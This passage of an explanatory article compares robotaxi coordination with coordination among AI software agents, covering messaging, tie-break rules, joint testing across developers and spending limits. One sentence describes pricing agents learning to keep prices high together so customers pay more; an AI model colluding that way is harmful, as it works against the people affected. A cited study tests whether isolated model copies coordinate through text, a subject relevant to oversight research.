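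Software agents can also exchange messages more easily, often in plain language. Hammond and colleagues note that if two agents want the same thing and can communicate, one can announce its plan and the other can follow. But both have to connect the words to the same actions, which is harder if they use different tools. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) used 300 pairs of words to test whether isolated copies of a language model could coordinate through written text. Most of the seven models could do this when the rules let them write freely, but pairs of different models did consistently worse.

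Communicating doesn't settle who decides, either. Suppose two people's scheduling assistants simultaneously propose different days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and each then switches to the other's choice. They still disagree, and they could keep swapping indefinitely. A rule that whoever called the meeting chooses the day would fix this.

Messages between software agents are also harder to check than the movements of cars. A car's sensors can confirm that another car has stopped, but a software agent may have only the other agent's report that it has finished a task.

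Other autonomous agents may differ from robotaxis most in their goals. Two robotaxis both lose far more from a crash than either gains by going first. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for failures between agents with the same goal and "conflict" for failures between agents with different goals. An agent buying a house aims for a lower price than the agent selling it, and no tie-breaking rule will change that. Sometimes agents should not cooperate at all, as when two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together and customers pay more.

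### Lessons that carry over

Testing agents from different developers together is probably the easiest lesson to apply. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. Joint tests can be cheap for language models. Hayler and colleagues spent about $1,000 on model access for all their experiments, while a road test of two robotaxis requires two cars and two cooperating companies. The number of combinations is still a problem, because ten models in five coding tools make 50 agents and 1,225 pairs, and every update requires new tests. Developers could start with the pairs that meet most often. The tunnel results suggest that they should also test separate runs of the same model together.

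Developers should also agree on specific tie-breaks for conflicts they can foresee, such as which of two agents may edit a file first. General principles are more useful for unforeseen situations, but the bridge game shows that these principles can replace one kind of failure with another.

Checking each agent separately can miss conflicts between them. Suppose one coding agent renames a function while another writes new code that uses the old name. Each change passes its own tests, but the combined program fails. CoSafe's roadside unit avoided a similar problem by checking the cars' new paths against each other, and software teams can test the combined program before they release it.

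The safe-distance formulas are much harder to transfer. They work because physics limits how far a car can travel before it stops, and developers can measure how hard it brakes. An agent that sends emails or moves money has no braking distance, so its developers would have to set other limits, such as how much it may spend without a person's approval.
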